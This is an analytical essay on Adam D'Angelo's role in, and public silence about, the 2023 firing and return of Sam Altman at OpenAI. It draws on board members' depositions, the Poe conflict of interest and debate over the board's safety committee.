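OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, while D'Angelo was a director. His vote is not publicly known, and he does not appear to have said whether he still holds the view he gave Forbes. He could argue that the Foundation's stake now gives a charity far more money than it had in 2023. That money would meet his hope of doing good, but it would not make OpenAI fundamentally different from other very large companies.

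### Two joint statements

Two days after the firing, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever stood by the decision in a memo to OpenAI's staff. They wrote that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company, and that removing him was the only way to defend its mission.

This is the closest thing to a public explanation from D'Angelo, but four people signed the memo, so it does not show what mattered most to him or how confident he was. Sutskever's signature was a poor guide to his views, because the next day he joined the employees demanding that the board resign.

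In March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale finished reviewing the ouster, OpenAI's board, including D'Angelo, expressed full confidence in Altman's leadership. Less than four months earlier, D'Angelo had been part of the board that announced Altman's removal. He has not explained the change, which is at least as puzzling as the original vote. He may have thought that new directors and an outside review had solved the problem of supervision, or he may have decided that OpenAI could not hold together without Altman.

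### How far the silence goes

D'Angelo said little about the board well before the ouster. In early 2023, a reporter from the Verge asked him at a San Francisco conference, where he had come to talk about Poe, whether OpenAI was looking for directors to replace Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis. He said yes but declined to elaborate. The reporter recalled the exchange on 29 November in *OpenAI’s board needs to say something* (2023), a column complaining that the directors had still offered no evidence for firing Altman.

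Since then, D'Angelo does not appear to have explained his vote in any interview or on X. Even in his long conversation with Rick Rubin, his seat on OpenAI's board came up only in passing.

Lawyers in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in April 2026, questioned people involved in the ouster under oath. The depositions unsealed in January 2026 included those of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Heath does not name D'Angelo among them, and Big Technology does not include him in its list of witnesses from the first two weeks of the trial. He may have given evidence that remains sealed, but no testimony from him appears to be public.

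### What the other directors have said

Toner gave her first extensive account in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). She said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024) quotes her as saying that "all four of us who fired him" had reached the same conclusion about him. D'Angelo has neither confirmed nor disputed this publicly.

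McCauley was more specific in her deposition. A lawyer listed six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had not approved them all.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without that board's review.
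- He did not tell the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review.

The lawyer supplied the wording and McCauley mostly answered yes, so the list may be tidier than the directors' reasoning was at the time.

Toner has denied that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI's work. She said they acted because they could not supervise the company effectively. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, gave a similar account in 2024 while criticising Toner for continuing to discuss the matter. He said WilmerHale had found that the directors had not removed Altman because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

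McCauley's list is compatible with this. Several of the incidents involved safety reviews, but her complaint was about what Altman had told the board, and she could make it without thinking that a particular model was dangerous. If D'Angelo's reasons were similar, his vote shows that he cared about honest reporting to the board, but not that he was especially frightened of AI.

### D'Angelo's part in the firing

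The most direct evidence about D'Angelo comes from Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025. Before the firing, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, using a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Asked which of them had requested it, Sutskever said it was "most likely Adam D'Angelo", who had asked whether he had screenshots. He then said the request might have come from all three.

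D'Angelo therefore probably helped to build the case against Altman. But the case had a serious weakness, because most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her account with several of the people it concerned, nor did he know of any director who had. D'Angelo may have made his own enquiries without telling Sutskever, but if he relied on the memo alone, he depended heavily on one executive's version of events. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, though D'Angelo had been a director for five years and had run a company for longer.

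Toner's deposition suggests that D'Angelo had been scrutinising Altman for some time. She said he took his duties more seriously after OpenAI showed the directors GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, because the technology seemed to be advancing. At a dinner with founders and investors, people asked him how OpenAI's start-up fund worked. He emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman, supposedly an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI, owned the fund.

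D'Angelo also joined McCauley and Toner in objecting when Altman proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman who was expected to return to the board. Altman dropped the idea.

A conscientious director might be expected to do this, and it gives D'Angelo a plausible reason to distrust Altman that is unrelated to Poe. However, the account comes from an ally in the dispute, and D'Angelo has not given his own version.

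### Confidentiality and legal caution

The simplest explanation for his silence is that he is still a director. Board members have to keep confidences, and they can do little good if their colleagues expect to read about private discussions in the press. In the first weeks, he also had an inquiry to wait for. In *OpenAI: Altman Returns*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that Altman and the board were wise and honourable to avoid questions about the dispute until the inquiry had finished.

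Legal pressure on the directors had begun even earlier. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner had complained a company lawyer tried to intimidate her during the crisis. Musk's first lawsuit followed in February 2024, and any sensible lawyer would have told D'Angelo not to discuss evidence that might come up in court.

If D'Angelo spoke about the ouster, he would also risk contradicting his own board. In an article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley, who had voted with him to remove Altman, accused Altman of lying. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reported that the current directors rejected the allegations.

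Confidentiality explains why he has not described private meetings, but it is a weaker excuse for saying nothing at all, since the inquiry ended in March 2024 and the other three directors who voted to remove Altman have revealed much of what happened. He could say whether he still thinks the vote was right without disclosing any documents. Doing so would probably strain his relationship with Altman, which matters to a director who hopes to influence him.

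### The negotiator who kept his seat

Profiles in Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal presented D'Angelo as a go-between who helped negotiate Altman's return and remained on the board as part of the settlement. By their account, he has kept quiet because he had to stay acceptable to both sides.

The terms of the deal offer some support. According to the Verge column, Altman and Brockman initially wanted every director who voted for the firing to resign. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, which forced a compromise in which D'Angelo stayed and Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* argued that the old board's silence had doomed it, but credited the board with getting a new governance structure in place.

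An apparent disagreement between D'Angelo and Toner about what was worth saving may also have mattered. Sutskever testified that when executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her position has some basis in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles. Under the Charter, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, the mission is fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. D'Angelo has not said whether he agreed with Toner, but he helped make a deal that kept the company together.

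McCauley recalled in her deposition, with some uncertainty, that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor as a possible director months before that deal, and that Taylor had raised his own long connection with Altman as a potential conflict. She doubted that Taylor could be impartial, but D'Angelo accepted him as chair. D'Angelo may have trusted Taylor because he was open about the conflict, or he may have had no better candidate whom Altman would accept. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's independence.

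The settlement kept D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman, on the board and added directors who had not taken part in the fight. Altman gave up his own board seat but regained it in March 2024, less than four months later. D'Angelo has remained on the board since, but how effective a check he is depends on decisions that outsiders rarely see.

### Did Poe influence his vote?

A more hostile explanation is that D'Angelo acted to protect Poe. The timing made this theory attractive. In October 2023 he announced payments for people who built chatbots on Poe. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced tools for building chatbots inside ChatGPT and a store that would eventually pay their creators. Eleven days after that, D'Angelo voted to fire Altman.

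OpenAI's leaders had been arguing about D'Angelo's board seat since the spring. Toner testified that Altman emailed the directors in April 2023 to suggest that D'Angelo should leave because his conflict of interest had become too large. She was surprised because the board had already decided which conflicts were unacceptable. It would exclude people closely involved with companies that trained advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, did not train its own models.

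When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. In May 2026 Brockman told the court that he had favoured removing D'Angelo or having him recuse himself from some board business.

Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo before going further. She later learned that Altman either had not done so or had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove someone who had begun to govern the company more actively.

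Brockman's concern was reasonable even if Toner is right about his motives. A customer who sits on his supplier's board may learn about its prices and plans before his competitors do, and the supplier's employees may not know whether they are talking to a client or to someone who can fire their boss. The board's test covered rivals that trained models but missed a company that competed for the same users. It would have been sensible for D'Angelo to recuse himself from decisions about ChatGPT's consumer products.

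Altman was much kinder about the conflict of interest once D'Angelo had agreed to his return. He posted on X that D'Angelo had always been open about it, had recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave the board if necessary. The post was worded like a settlement, and 9to5Mac (2024) said a lawyer had clearly written parts of Altman's public messages at the time. But Altman had little reason to invent an offer to resign, so the post is still evidence in D'Angelo's favour.

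There is no known evidence that Poe motivated D'Angelo's vote. The three directors who voted with him had no known stake in Poe and have given other reasons for their votes. Firing Altman also seems unlikely to have helped Quora, since OpenAI would have kept ChatGPT and its chatbot tools, and Poe relied on OpenAI for some of its most popular models. If D'Angelo had a private motive, resentment over the attempt to remove him is more plausible, but that is also a guess.

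D'Angelo's conflict of interest would have mattered even if he had recused himself from the vote on Altman, because the other three directors who voted to remove Altman would have been one short of a majority on the six-member board. The firing depended on the vote of the one director whose business overlapped with OpenAI's, which is a good reason for him to explain himself.

### Does he owe the public an explanation?

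The Verge column argued that he and his colleagues did, and that their silence was encouraging conspiracy theories and was unfair to OpenAI's employees, investors and the two million developers who relied on its technology. Some people inside the company had similar complaints. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, reports Murati's testimony that the board had not followed a trustworthy or transparent process, even though she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and still thought he had undermined her. Zilis was more troubled by the aftermath, and said that the firm hired to investigate had not told the public what really happened.

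Toner and McCauley have since answered much of this criticism, but D'Angelo still has authority at OpenAI and they don't, so the public has more reason to want his account. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). If a board is supposed to prevent such control, people need some idea of when its members would act and what would make them back down.

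A full explanation of the ouster could make it harder for D'Angelo to supervise OpenAI's executives, who might be less frank with a director who had publicly criticised them. But a short statement of what he learned from it would be much less risky. He could say, for example, whether he would now demand more evidence before firing a chief executive, or prepare the staff better.

### Whitmer's doubt about the committee

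D'Angelo now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the formal power to block a product. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped to organise Not For Private Gain, doubts that its volunteer directors would use that power against a valuable product when billions of dollars and the jobs of people they know may depend on the result.

D'Angelo's history gives some support to both sides. In November 2023 he voted to remove Sam Altman as CEO, which put an extremely valuable company at risk, so he is capable of defying its management. But within days, pressure from employees and investors helped reverse the decision, and he took part in the negotiations. He may have learned that he should prepare more carefully next time, or that the board cannot win such a fight.

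Zico Kolter's testimony that the committee twice asked for a release to be delayed is better evidence that it will act, but a delay hurts OpenAI much less than a permanent refusal. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), so they evidently did not think the existing committee was enough.

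D'Angelo does not appear to have answered Whitmer. He could do so without discussing any particular model, by saying what evidence would persuade him to block a release and whether he would resign if the company overruled him.
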